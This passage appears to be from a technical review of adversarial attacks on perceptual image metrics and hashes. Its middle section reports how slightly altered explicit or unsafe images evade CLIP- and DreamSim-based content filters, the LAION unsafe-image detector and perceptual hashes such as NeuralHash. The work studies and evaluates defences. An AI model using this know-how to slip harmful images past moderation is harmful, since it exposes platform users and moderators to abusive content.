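Ghildyal and Liu also tried the opposite attack, which perturbs the candidate that people found less similar, lowering its distance until the metric ranks it first. This flipped 59.9% of the answers that LPIPS with AlexNet had got right, compared with 78% for the original attack. Part of the difference may be that distances cannot fall below zero. An attacker usually has plenty of room to raise a distance, but little room to get below the better candidate's distance if it is already very small. The lower rate is still high enough to matter when people use LPIPS to compare image-processing methods, because a visibly worse result could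 get the better score without looking any better.

Another attack, stAdv, moves pixels instead of changing their brightness directly. It gives each pixel a small displacement and computes the new image by interpolating between neighbouring values. Its objective rewards a larger LPIPS distance and penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, because uneven movement makes the distortion visible.

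On BAPPS, stAdv flipped 4,658 of the 11,303 answers that LPIPS with AlexNet got right, or 41%. Ghildyal and Liu then discarded images whose root mean square change was above 3 levels, and others whose changes they did not judge strictly imperceptible by eye. This left 2,726 flips, or 24% of the 11,303. The flip rate depends heavily on how the attacker balances the two terms. On PieAPP images of 256 × 256 pixels, the settings used on BAPPS flipped only 2.4% of the answers. Multiplying the weight of the first term by 20 raised this to 47.8%, but also raised the mean change in the image from 0.8 levels to 3.7.

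### A weak attack on 2AFC scores

In R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari and colleagues report a much milder effect on BAPPS. They attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS, perturbing the first candidate, the second or both, and measured 2AFC scores on all six test sets, including questions on which people disagreed. The average score across the six sets fell from 69.8% to between 57.9% and 59.9% with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and to between 63.9% and 65.9% with an ℓ2 bound of 1.0. The largest drop on any single set was 15 points.

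The ℓ∞ bound is about twice the one with which Ghildyal and Liu flipped 78% of correct answers, so the drop should be larger. Choosing at random scores 50% on average, and a metric that always chose the less popular image would score at most 40%, because each question has five votes. A strong attacker who knows which image people preferred should push the score well below 50%, but Ghazanfari and colleagues report no ℓ∞ score below 51%.

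One possible explanation is that the attack in R-LPIPS raised the distance of the perturbed image whether or not people had preferred it. That would lower accuracy only on the questions where the perturbed image was the right answer, so the scores would fall towards 50% but not below it. This is only a guess about how R-LPIPS evaluated LPIPS, because its formula for adversarial training does use the human answer. Either way, Ghildyal and Liu's results show that LPIPS can do much worse under a smaller perturbation, so the scores in R-LPIPS probably reflect a weak attack.

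### The 0.5 threshold

Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the distance directly. For each image in the validation set of ImageNet-100, a subset of the ImageNet photographs with 100 classes, they looked for the perturbation that moved the network's features the farthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05}\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x)\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the vector of features and MSE is the mean squared error. In their histogram of the resulting LPIPS distances, nearly all images are above 0.5. They cite Laidlaw and colleagues for this value as the point at which people can see a difference. They describe an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 as nearly imperceptible. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, more than three times the 4/255 that Croce and colleagues allow.

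The threshold applies to an unsquared, unweighted distance, but the R-LPIPS formula is squared and weighted. The squaring alone would not weaken the result. If every weight were 1, a squared distance above 0.5 would mean an unsquared distance above 0.71, well past the threshold. If the histogram shows unsquared distances, the 0.5 line is already in the right place.

The weights are a bigger problem. If every weight were 2, an image with an unsquared, unweighted distance of 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold, would have a squared, weighted distance of 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, above it. Smaller weights would have the opposite effect. The histogram is good evidence that small pixel changes can produce large LPIPS distances, but its 0.5 line does not reliably mark where people would start to see a difference. The mean distance between different photographs, which Kettunen and colleagues use, is a safer reference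 point because it comes from the same version of the metric.

### DreamSim, CLIP and DINO

The APGD attack by Croce and colleagues on the reference image cut DreamSim's accuracy on NIGHTS to 0.5% with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. It also cut DreamSim's accuracy on BAPPS from 73.1% to 0.0%. Random answers would be right about half the time, so the attacker was controlling which answer DreamSim gave.

The failure occurs across architectures. Croce and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders, three vision transformers and one convolutional network (ConvNeXt), and none kept more than 0.1% accuracy under attack on either dataset. Training on human judgements did little to improve robustness. Tuning the ConvNeXt encoder on NIGHTS raised its ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 95.4% but left its accuracy under attack at 0.0%. Tuning DINO raised its accuracy under attack only from 1.1% to 3.6%.

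Ghazanfari and colleagues, in LipSim, also attacked the reference image with APGD, but with four ℓ2 bounds to measure how much perturbation is needed. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, and its single encoders are versions tuned on NIGHTS.

| Metric | No attack | ℓ2 = 0.5 | ℓ2 = 1.0 | ℓ2 = 2.0 | ℓ2 = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
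| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Croce and colleagues attacked the same four metrics with an ℓ2 bound of 3, and their results differ from those in the last column by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The smallest bound, an ℓ2 change of 0.5, already halves DreamSim's accuracy. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that change moves each value by a third of a brightness level, which an ordinary image file cannot store. An attacker who needs to save the image could instead change about 16,000 of its 150,528 values by one full level each, but this attack would probably be weaker because the attacker could no longer adjust every value freely. With a bound of 2, the even change is 1.3 levels per value and DreamSim's accuracy falls below 1%.

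Combining three encoders does not make DreamSim as robust as its strongest member. With a bound of 0.5 it does better than CLIP but much worse than OpenCLIP or DINO, and with a bound of 2 it does worse than all three. For a reference r and candidates a and b, DreamSim chooses b when

$$f(r)\cdot\left(\frac{f(b)}{\|f(b)\|}-\frac{f(a)}{\|f(a)\|}\right)>0$$

Because f concatenates three vectors, the left side is a sum of three terms, one per encoder. The attacker only has to change the sign of the total. If CLIP's features are the easiest to move, a large change in CLIP's term can outweigh the other two, even when the OpenCLIP and DINO terms still have the correct sign. On ordinary images, the sum helps because the other encoders can outweigh one encoder's mistake.

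Ghazanfari and colleagues also measured how far an attack could move DreamSim's distance. On 500 random ImageNet images, they used PGD with an ℓ2 bound of 1.0 to move each image's features as far as possible from their original position. The mean DreamSim distance between an image and its attacked copy was about 0.6, when it should be close to 0. A distance of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees between the two feature vectors.

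Attacked copies of NIGHTS images looked the same as the originals, while ordinary images at the same DreamSim distance from the originals showed plainly different content. The distance of 0.6 is 12 times the 0.05 gap at which DreamSim's training loss reaches zero. Training does not push the two candidates more than 0.05 apart, so a perturbation that moves the reference this far in feature space can easily reverse their order.

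## Attacks with partial access, including tests on content filters

PGD needs the metric's weights. Ghildyal and Liu also tested attackers who can only read the score, and others who have the weights of a different metric. Croce and colleagues tested a case closer to a real content filter, where the attacker knows the public encoder but not the reference images or the classifier that the filter combines with it.

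### One pixel and a score

Ghildyal and Liu ran the One-pixel attack, which needs only the metric's score, on the same 64 by 64 BAPPS patches as PGD. It flipped 82% of the answers that LPIPS with AlexNet had got right, compared with 78% for PGD, which had full access. The One-pixel attack's rate was 67% for DISTS, 66% for LPIPS with VGG, 43% for pixel ℓ2, 31% for WaDIQaM-FR and 18% for SSIM.

The One-pixel attack can do better than PGD with less information because it works under a different limit. PGD could move every colour value by at most 3.8 brightness levels, while the One-pixel attack could change its pixel by any amount. On a 64 by 64 patch, turning one black pixel white gives a root mean square change of 4.0 levels, three times the average for PGD's flips of LPIPS with AlexNet. In Ghildyal and Liu's example, the root mean square change is 1.38 levels, equivalent to moving all three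 colour values of one pixel by 88 levels. They consider such a change suitably imperceptible, but this is their judgement rather than a result from observers, and a dot with that much contrast might stand out against a plain background.

The two attacks also rank the metrics differently, so a metric's flip rate under one attack is a poor guide to its flip rate under another. DISTS was among the hardest to flip with PGD, at 21%, but the single-pixel attack flipped it in two cases out of three. WaDIQaM-FR flipped almost every time under PGD but resisted the single-pixel attack fairly well.

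SSIM's rate may be low because it compares small windows of the images and averages the results, so one pixel affects only the few windows that contain it. AlexNet's deepest layers reduce a 64 by 64 patch to a grid of 3 by 3 positions, and one pixel can influence most of them. On a 224 by 224 image, each layer's grid has at least 12 times as many positions, so one pixel would affect the average much less. The 82% was measured on small patches, and the attack would probably flip fewer answers on full photographs.

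### Images built against a different metric

An attacker who can't query the target at all can build images against LPIPS, whose weights are public, and hope that they fool other metrics too. For this test, Ghildyal and Liu used stAdv, the attack that moves pixels instead of recolouring them. With u_p and v_p for the sideways and vertical displacement of pixel p, it minimises

$$50\left(\frac{s_o}{s_o+s_a}\right)^2+0.05\sum_p\sum_{q}\sqrt{(u_p-u_q)^2+(v_p-v_q)^2}$$

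As before, s_a and s_o are the distances from the reference to the attacked candidate and to the other one, and q runs over the four neighbours of p. If s_a starts at 0.1 and s_o is 0.4, the first term starts at 50 × 0.64 = 32 and falls to 12.5 when the two distances are equal. Making the distances equal therefore lowers the total as long as the second term rises by less than 19.5. Moving one isolated pixel by one position adds 0.4 to the second term, because the sum counts the pixel's pairing with each of its four neighbours twice. Moving the entire patch by one position adds nothing, since all the displacements are equal.

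Ghildyal and Liu used the 2,726 stAdv images that passed both their pixel error limit and their visual check. The mean change in these images is 1.58 levels. The pixel error limit may have removed some images with invisible changes, because slightly shifting fine texture produces a large pixel error.

They then tested other metrics on these images. In a second version, they ran 20 steps of PGD against LPIPS with AlexNet on the original candidates, and in a third they applied the 20 PGD steps to the stAdv images. The table gives the share of each metric's correct answers that flipped. PIM-1 is a version of the Perceptual Information Metric, which is trained on neighbouring video frames, not human judgements. ST-LPIPS is Ghildyal and Liu's own shift-tolerant redesign of LPIPS.

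| Metric | stAdv | 20 PGD steps | stAdv and 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ2 | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 21% | 26% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| DISTS | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 35% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| PIM-1 | 31% | 33% | 39% |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 4% | 8% | 13% |

The stAdv images transfer poorly to LPIPS with VGG, even though it uses the same formula as the AlexNet version they were built to fool. One reason is that stAdv stops as soon as the AlexNet version's answer flips, so the images are changed only just enough to flip it. The PGD attack ran for all 20 steps whether or not the answer had already flipped, and its images transfer far better.

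Displaced pixels alone flip 31% of PIM-1's answers, and the PGD steps add only 8 percentage points. PIM was robust to small shifts of the image in earlier tests, but those shifts were uniform, a much simpler change than the uneven displacements of stAdv. The displaced images also flip more answers for E-LPIPS than for plain LPIPS with VGG, 21% compared with 6%, although E-LPIPS's averaging over random transformations helps against the images with PGD noise.

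ST-LPIPS and WaDIQaM-FR have low transfer rates, but direct attacks can still fool them. Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS directly, using PGD on the PieAPP questions, and flipped 82% of its correct answers at 64 by 64 pixels and 48% at 256 by 256. WaDIQaM-FR has the lowest transfer rate in the table but the highest flip rate under direct PGD. A metric's transfer rate depends on how much it has in common with the source of the attack, as well as on how stable it is.

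Some of the flips don't come from shared network features, since PGD noise built against LPIPS also flips 21% of the answers from SSIM, which has no network. The selection of questions probably raises all the rates a little, because images that fooled LPIPS with a small change are likely to come from questions where the candidates had close scores, and those scores may have been close on other metrics too.

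The selected examples also don't show how many attempts fail. Ghildyal and Liu started from 11,303 questions, and the stAdv images changed the answer of LPIPS with VGG on 131 of them, just over 1%. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can pick from thousands of images, but an attacker who has to succeed with one particular image needs a much higher one.

Attacks barely transfer between metrics on the PieAPP questions, where people's preferences are clearer and the images larger. Ghildyal and Liu tested other metrics on 635 images for which 20 PGD steps had flipped the ranking given by LPIPS with AlexNet. LPIPS with VGG lost 11% of its correct answers, and no other metric lost more than 7%. PIM-1 lost 3.9% and E-LPIPS 1.4%. The scores did get worse, but seldom by enough to change the ranking. A copy detector compares each score with a fixed threshold, so a shift too small to reverse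 a clear ranking can still change the detector's decision if the score was near the threshold.

### Filters with a public encoder

A simple content filter keeps a pool of labelled reference images, finds the one most similar to each upload, and gives the upload the same label. Croce and colleagues built such filters using several metrics to measure similarity. The pool had 500 ordinary images, 500 sexually explicit ones and 500 suggestive ones. The suggestive images served as a buffer class for uncertain cases. The test images were not in the pool.

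The attacker could compute gradients through the encoder but had no access to the pool. This is realistic for a service that uses a public encoder and keeps its pool private. The bound was 8/255 in ℓ∞, twice the bound used to test the same metrics on NIGHTS. The table gives percentages. An image is caught if the filter labels it explicit and missed if it is labeled ordinary. The rest fall in the buffer class. The last column gives the share of ordinary images that the filter labels correctly without an attack.

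| Metric | Explicit images caught, no attack | Caught under attack | Missed under attack | Ordinary images cleared, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| DINO | 86.8 | 12.7 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 | 84.0 | 88.6 |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| LipSim | 65.8 | 26.2 | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 84.4 | 67.1 | 26.9 | 80.2 |
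| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.2 | 75.0 | 18.6 | 88.6 |

Hiding the pool gave very little protection. Pictures of the same kind lie close together in an encoder's feature space, so an altered image that has moved towards ordinary pictures in general will usually also be close to one in the pool. DreamSim, the most accurate filter on unaltered explicit images, classified 84% of the altered ones as ordinary.

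The adversarially trained CLIP kept most of its accuracy under attack and was almost as accurate as the original CLIP on unaltered images. If moderators reviewed the buffer class as well as the explicit class, they would see 81.4% of the altered images with this encoder and 11.0% with the original CLIP. R-LPIPS seems to do better under attack than CLIP or DreamSim, but its 35.2% accuracy is close to the 33% that random labels would give, and it clears only 40.2% of ordinary images.

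Tuning on human judgements didn't help the filter much. After Croce and colleagues tuned the adversarially trained CLIP on NIGHTS, it missed only 9.0% of the altered explicit images, but it cleared 78.4% of ordinary ones, down from 88.6%. They suggest that the tuned metrics overfit to the 2AFC task.

An attacker can also make ordinary images look explicit to the filter, for example to flood moderators with false reports. Under this attack, CLIP correctly cleared 1.0% of ordinary images and DreamSim 0.8%. The adversarially trained CLIP cleared 50.6%, down from 88.6% without the attack. This 38-point drop is more than twice its 17-point drop on explicit images, so it protects much better against missed explicit images than against false reports.

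Croce and colleagues repeated the test with pools of 500 gun photographs from ImageNet and 500 pictures of animals and everyday objects from Flickr. Detection of guns fell from 99.1% to 9.9% with CLIP and from 98.2% to 19.5% with DreamSim, but only from 98.0% to 92.4% with the adversarially trained CLIP. This last result probably overstates the encoder's robustness, because its adversarial training used ImageNet and may have included the same gun photographs, which come from ImageNet's training set.

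In a third test, similar to a search for copies, the metric is given a photograph of a landmark in Oxford or Paris and has to find other photographs of the same landmark among several thousand. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 when all the correct photographs rank first. The attacker again had no access to the pool and tried to move the query's features as far as possible from their original position, with a bound of 4/255. On the medium-difficulty questions for Paris, the score fell from 74.6 to 2.4 with CLIP and from 69.4 to 3.2 with DreamSim. The adversarially trained CLIP started lower, at 64.1, and fell to 58.6. Each city had only 70 query photographs, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter.

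### The LAION detector

LAION-5B is a very large public collection of links to captioned images, which developers use to train models such as CLIP. After links to child sexual abuse material were discovered in it, its publisher LAION removed links by comparing images with hashes of known material. LAION also used an automatic detector of unsafe images, which filtered out 176 million images, about 3% of the collection. The detector is a small classifier on top of a public CLIP encoder.

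Croce and colleagues attacked this detector with the same bound of 8/255. It caught 99.6% of unsafe images when they were unaltered, 28.2% when the attacker knew the encoder but not the classifier, and none when the attacker knew both. Keeping the classifier secret therefore gave some protection, but an attacker with only the public encoder still lowered the detection rate by 71 points.

A filter based on the adversarially trained CLIP and the small reference pool detected 98.4% of unsafe images without an attack and 82.8% under attack. Croce and colleagues then combined the two detectors, rejecting an image if either one classified it as unsafe.

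| | Unsafe caught | Unsafe caught, attacked | Safe cleared | Safe cleared, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Both combined | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

An unsafe image gets through the combined detector only if both detectors miss it, so the combination catches more unsafe images. A safe image gets through only if both detectors clear it, so an attacker who wants it rejected needs to fool only one, which is why the share of safe images cleared falls to 9.3% under attack. Even without an attack, the combination rejects 104 of every 1,000 safe images, while the LAION detector alone rejects 18. Croce and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for building a dataset, where the main aim is to keep unsafe images out. It would be much harder to accept on a platform where each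 rejected image belongs to a user.

The 91.0% applies to an attacker who doesn't know LAION's classifier. If the attacker knew the classifier, they could fool it every time, and the combination would then depend entirely on the adversarially trained CLIP, which caught 82.8% on its own.

This test is the closest to practice because LAION used its detector on a real dataset, but Croce and colleagues attacked only the detector, not the process that collects images and passes them to it. Their images are 224 by 224 pixels, while a service usually receives larger files and resizes or compresses them, which could weaken a perturbation. An attacker could also design the perturbation to survive those steps, and the test doesn't settle whether the attack would still work. The researchers describe the work on unsafe images as a proof of concept, with a small pool because storing many such images on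 their servers is a problem. The results show that a public encoder is a weak basis for a filter, but they don't give the failure rate of any particular service, which may have other checks, such as the hashes LAION used.

### Defending perceptual hashes

Many platforms look for copies with a perceptual hash, which reduces an image to a short code so that similar images get similar codes. The platform stores the codes of its reference images and reports a match when an upload's code is close enough to one of them. Modern hashes compute the code with a neural network, so they have the same weakness as DreamSim. To evade a match, an attacker alters a copy so that its code is too far from the original's.

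In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight such hashes, including Apple's NeuralHash, and a defence called DualShield that leaves the hash's network unchanged. When a platform compares two images, DualShield adds random noise to both many times and uses the majority result. It also changes each reference image slightly before publication so that altered copies will still match. The table gives the share of attacks that evaded a match, averaged across all eight hashes.

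| | Attacker knows everything, including the defence | Attacker has no access to the network |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Random noise only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Noise and altered references | 11.8% | 1.3% |

Without a defence, an attacker who lacks access to the network succeeds on average about a fifth as often as one who has it. The success rate without access ranges from 0% for two of the hashes to 73.1% for SSCD, a network designed for copy detection.

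Most of the protection against the weaker attacker comes from altering the references before publication. A platform can do this for a photographer's new picture, but not for a harmful image already circulating, because the attacker has the original. For those images the only defense left is the random noise, which reduces the weaker attacker's success rate by just 2.6 points.

The success rate also depends heavily on how far the attacker may change the image. Sun and colleagues used ℓ2 bounds of 40, 90 and 180, and the attacker with full knowledge succeeded against DualShield in 0.09%, 4.6% and 30.8% of cases. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest bound is 13 times the one Croce and colleagues used on NIGHTS. On a 224 by 224 image, it would allow a change of 26 brightness levels per value, which people could easily see. Sun and colleagues report that image quality falls sharply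 between the smallest bound and the largest, so many successful attacks at 180 would produce visibly damaged copies.

DualShield also guarantees that no change to the upload below a certain ℓ2 length can turn a match into a non-match. This length is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and p is a cautious estimate of how often the noisy comparisons agree. The guaranteed length averages about 0.3, less than a hundredth of the length of the smallest attack's change. Seven of the eight hashes have the same average, 0.2993. This is probably the most that the chosen noise and number of samples can certify, because one of the seven, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, so its noisy comparisons should almost always agree. The equal averages therefore don't show that the seven hashes are equally stable.

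C-PDQ also shows why an evasion rate means little without the false-match rate. DualShield reduced successful attacks on C-PDQ to 0%, but a hash that matches everything is useless for finding copies. When C-PDQ is excluded, the average success rate of full-knowledge attacks on DualShield is 13.5% instead of 11.8%.

The defence can visibly alter the reference images. For DINOHash, a hash based on DINO, the altered references have an average SSIM of only 0.70 with the originals, where 1 means identical. The example Sun and colleagues give shows changes in texture, although they call the changes imperceptible. The defence also makes ordinary edits better at evading some hashes. Edits such as cropping, rotation and compression, which need no knowledge of the network, evaded SSCD in 0.5% of cases before the defence and 23.6% after it, mostly through cropping and rotation.

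## What human studies show about adversarial images

Most of the attacks described so far succeed only if people can't see the change to the image. A missed change, however, requires people to see a difference that the metric scores as small. The researchers who built these attacks mostly relied on a pixel bound or their own inspection of the images to judge what people would see, but Laidlaw and colleagues asked a large number of people.

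### The same-or-different study

Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pairs of images, each consisting of a photograph from ImageNet-100 and the same photograph after an attack on an image classifier. The two images appeared in random order for one second each, separated by a blank screen lasting a quarter of a second, and the participant said whether the images were the same or different. The paper that introduced LPIPS used the same procedure for its second test. An attack's perceptibility is the share of its pairs that participants called different.

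The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each. Two use ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds, one changes the frequency values that JPEG compression stores, stAdv moves pixels, and ReColorAdv shifts colours. PPGD and LPA search for any change that fools the classifier while keeping the LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, under a limit. Each attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it. The table gives the share of image pairs that participants called different.

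| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8 brightness levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 (600, 1,200 and 2,400 on the 0–255 scale) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG frequencies | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS limit 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS limit 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical image pairs different, so an alteration that people report in 7% of pairs is close to invisible. If people make this mistake equally often on altered pairs, we can estimate the share in which they really saw a change by subtracting 0.041 from the reported rate and dividing by 0.959. This lowers 11% to about 7%, and 39% to about 36%.

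The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. Laidlaw and colleagues describe about 1,000 answers for each combination of attack and strength, but the 21 combinations would then need 21,000 answers. The stated total gives about 670 answers on 133 pairs for each table entry, so differences of two or three points between entries mean little.

These figures give a rough idea of how visible the perturbations in earlier experiments were. Croce and colleagues attacked DreamSim on NIGHTS with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, where people in this study called 11% of pairs different, so most of those perturbations, but not all, are probably invisible. The content filter tests used a bound of 8/255, where people called 39% of pairs different. Some of the explicit images that got past the filters may therefore have looked altered, though that would not necessarily deter someone from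 uploading them. The change of almost 13 levels in R-LPIPS is well beyond the largest ℓ∞ bound in the table, so the paper's description of it as nearly imperceptible is doubtful.

The check is rough because noise built to fool a hardened classifier has a different pattern from noise built to fool DreamSim, and may be easier or harder to see at the same size.

### What the correlation of 0.94 covers

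Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether LPIPS predicts these answers by comparing the mean LPIPS distance of each attack's image pairs with the attack's perceptibility. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS with AlexNet, the highest of any network they tried. Even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than ℓ2 distance.

Each data point in this correlation is an average over one attack at one strength. There are 21 such points, and 2,800 pairs behind them. Averaging can hide a great deal of error on single images. Suppose that the 21 average distances track visibility perfectly, but that single pairs scatter around their group's average three times as widely as the averages differ from one another. If the scatter has nothing to do with visibility, averaging over 133 pairs almost removes it, and the correlation for the averages is

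$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/133}}\approx 0.97$$

For single pairs, the correlation with the group's visibility is 1/√(1+9), or about 0.32. The actual scatter may be smaller, but a correlation of 0.94 between averages doesn't rule out this much scatter.

The study design also increases the correlation, because making an attack stronger raises both its LPIPS distance and its visibility. Any reasonable distance will therefore rise with visibility within each attack. LPIPS is better than ℓ2 at putting different kinds of attack on roughly the same scale.

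At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people called 9% of the PPGD pairs different but 27% of the LPA pairs. PPGD needed a limit of 1 to become as visible as LPA was at 0.5. Part of this gap could arise if PPGD's images stay further inside the limit. But LPA's images show that an attacker can make noticeable changes while keeping LPIPS under 0.5. LPA aimed only to fool a classifier, so an attack that aimed for visible changes could probably go further.

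LPA's perceptibility also rises gradually, from 14% to 27% to 45%, with no jump at an LPIPS distance of 0.5. R-LPIPS nevertheless treats 0.5 as the threshold above which people can notice a difference.

The 0.94 is compatible with the attacks on LPIPS because none of the seven attacks it describes tried to raise LPIPS. The false-alarm images of Kettunen and colleagues would have a very large LPIPS distance and, if they look as similar to the originals as the researchers claim, low perceptibility. They would lie far from the line that the seven attacks follow.

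### How attack papers support "imperceptible"

Kettunen and colleagues use a small ℓ2 distance as a proxy for human similarity in their false-alarm attack. They show examples from 30 photographs for readers to judge. Judging from the table, this proxy seems to work at small ℓ2 bounds and fail at larger ones, since perceptibility rises from 8% to 51% as the bound quadruples.

Ghildyal and Liu chose the limit of 30 PGD rounds by looking at the altered images, and they checked the results by eye. Of the 3,327 stAdv images that passed their limit on pixel error, they removed 601 (18%) because they judged the changes visible or doubtful. They also cite a user study from the original stAdv paper in which people could not distinguish the altered images, but those images came from attacks on classifiers. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called between 8% and 37% of stAdv pairs different,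 depending on the strength of the attack, so a finding at one strength does not apply to another.

The evidence is stronger for Ghildyal and Liu's PGD images. For LPIPS with AlexNet, the root mean square change in these images averages 1.3 levels. The smallest ℓ2 bound in the table corresponds to about 1.5 levels on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and people called 8% of pairs different at that bound. The image sizes and attack targets differ, but the comparison supports the claim that most of these flips come from changes people would miss.

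Ghildyal and Liu also assume that people would still prefer the same image after the attack, but they did not have people vote on the altered images. This assumption is safest where voters originally agreed. On BAPPS, people score only 73.9% against one another's choices, and all five voters agreed on just a third of the validation questions. If the vote was three to two, a metric that changes its answer hasn't clearly made a mistake.

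A metric could in principle score above the human average of 73.9%, which is often treated as the ceiling, by always choosing the image that most people chose. Individual people score lower because they sometimes side with the minority. Given that human average, such a metric could score anywhere from 73.9% to about 85% across the whole test.

Some papers use LPIPS itself as evidence that a change is invisible. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack that makes detectors of AI-generated images fail. The paper judges visibility by LPIPS and SSIM, and calls one version of the attack reasonably imperceptible at an LPIPS distance of about 0.24. It also reports that JPEG compression produced lower LPIPS distances despite adding significant artefacts, which is a good reason to doubt LPIPS as a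 measure of visibility.

*RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing such detectors, by contrast treats a low LPIPS value as evidence of low measured distortion, not that people can't see the change. With an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, its images have an average LPIPS distance of 0.24, the same value as above, but the paper describes their structural changes as clearly measurable. SSIM is 0.63 for these images and about 0.96 for those in the other paper. The two LPIPS values may come from different networks, but a reader could not tell from 0.24 alone which description applied.

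### People in the attack loop

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, made human judgement part of their attack on models that rate an image's quality without an original for comparison. They give several reasons not to rely on a metric to keep the change invisible. Two images at the same distance from an original can differ greatly in quality, and the right limit on distance depends on the picture. PGD also tends to make the largest change the limit allows, which pushes the image towards the edge of visibility.

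They therefore replaced the fixed limit with a trade-off. Write D for the distance from the original x₀, q for the quality model's score and m₀ for the average human rating of the original. The attack solves

$$\max_x\; -D(x,x_0)+\lambda\,\big(q(x)-m_0\big)^2$$

A larger λ favours a bigger error in the quality score over a smaller distance. The distance D was the ℓ∞ distance, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS in turn. The attacks targeted four quality models on 12 photographs with 32 values of λ each, and the results were rounded to whole brightness levels, as in an ordinary image file.

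Fifteen observers then viewed each altered image and its original for one second each, under controlled lighting, and said whether they looked different. An image passed if people failed to tell it from the original at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept the passing version that changed the quality score most, which gave 192 images. Nearly all the pixel changes in these images were below 4/255.

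The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and human ratings across the 12 originals and their 12 altered copies. For unaltered images, the correlation was at least 0.90 for every model.

| Quality model | ℓ∞ as distance | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE (handmade statistics) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CORNIA (learned codebook) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
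| Ma19 (neural network) | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| UNIQUE (neural network) | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

All four models failed, whichever distance the attack used. Images made to attack one model affected the others much less, and the other models' correlations stayed between 0.61 and 0.98.

Here people checked the images that fooled the model, which is stronger evidence than a pixel bound. The check is still lenient. If each observer judged each pair once, an image would pass even if three of the 15 saw the change. An image that 35% of people could tell apart would have about a 17% chance of passing. The attack also tends to select such images, because it keeps the version with the largest effect. Although LPIPS helped to keep the changes small, the attack was not designed to fool it, so the experiment does not measure how badly LPIPS can fail.

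### Studies since 2024

Recent perceptibility studies vary greatly in what they can establish. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of face images and said which one was perturbed, or that they were the same. With a bound of 4/255, their 780 answers were no better than chance. *IAP* (2025) tested an attack that confines its change to a patch of the image. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs. For an older patch attack they did so in 94.5% of pairs, which shows that they were paying attention.

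*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people spotted 42% of images altered with a bound of 16/255, and 27.4% at 8/255. The paper counts the remaining 58% at the larger bound as passing the human check. But if people also labelled 42% of clean images as perturbed, they would be guessing, and they did mislabel more clean images at the smaller bound. In a second test, participants picked the 20 most perturbed images out of 40, believing that half were clean. All 40 were altered, ten by each of four attacks, so the average detection rate had to be 50%. The new attack's rate of about 30% shows only that its images looked cleaner than those of two other attacks, at 84% and 54%. The earlier version of the same attack also had a rate of about 30%.

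The most carefully designed study is *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025). It tests attacks with no pixel bound, such as recolouring an object or regenerating the picture with an image generator. Participants had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real), with six attention checks mixed in. Of 599 people invited, 346 gave usable ratings.

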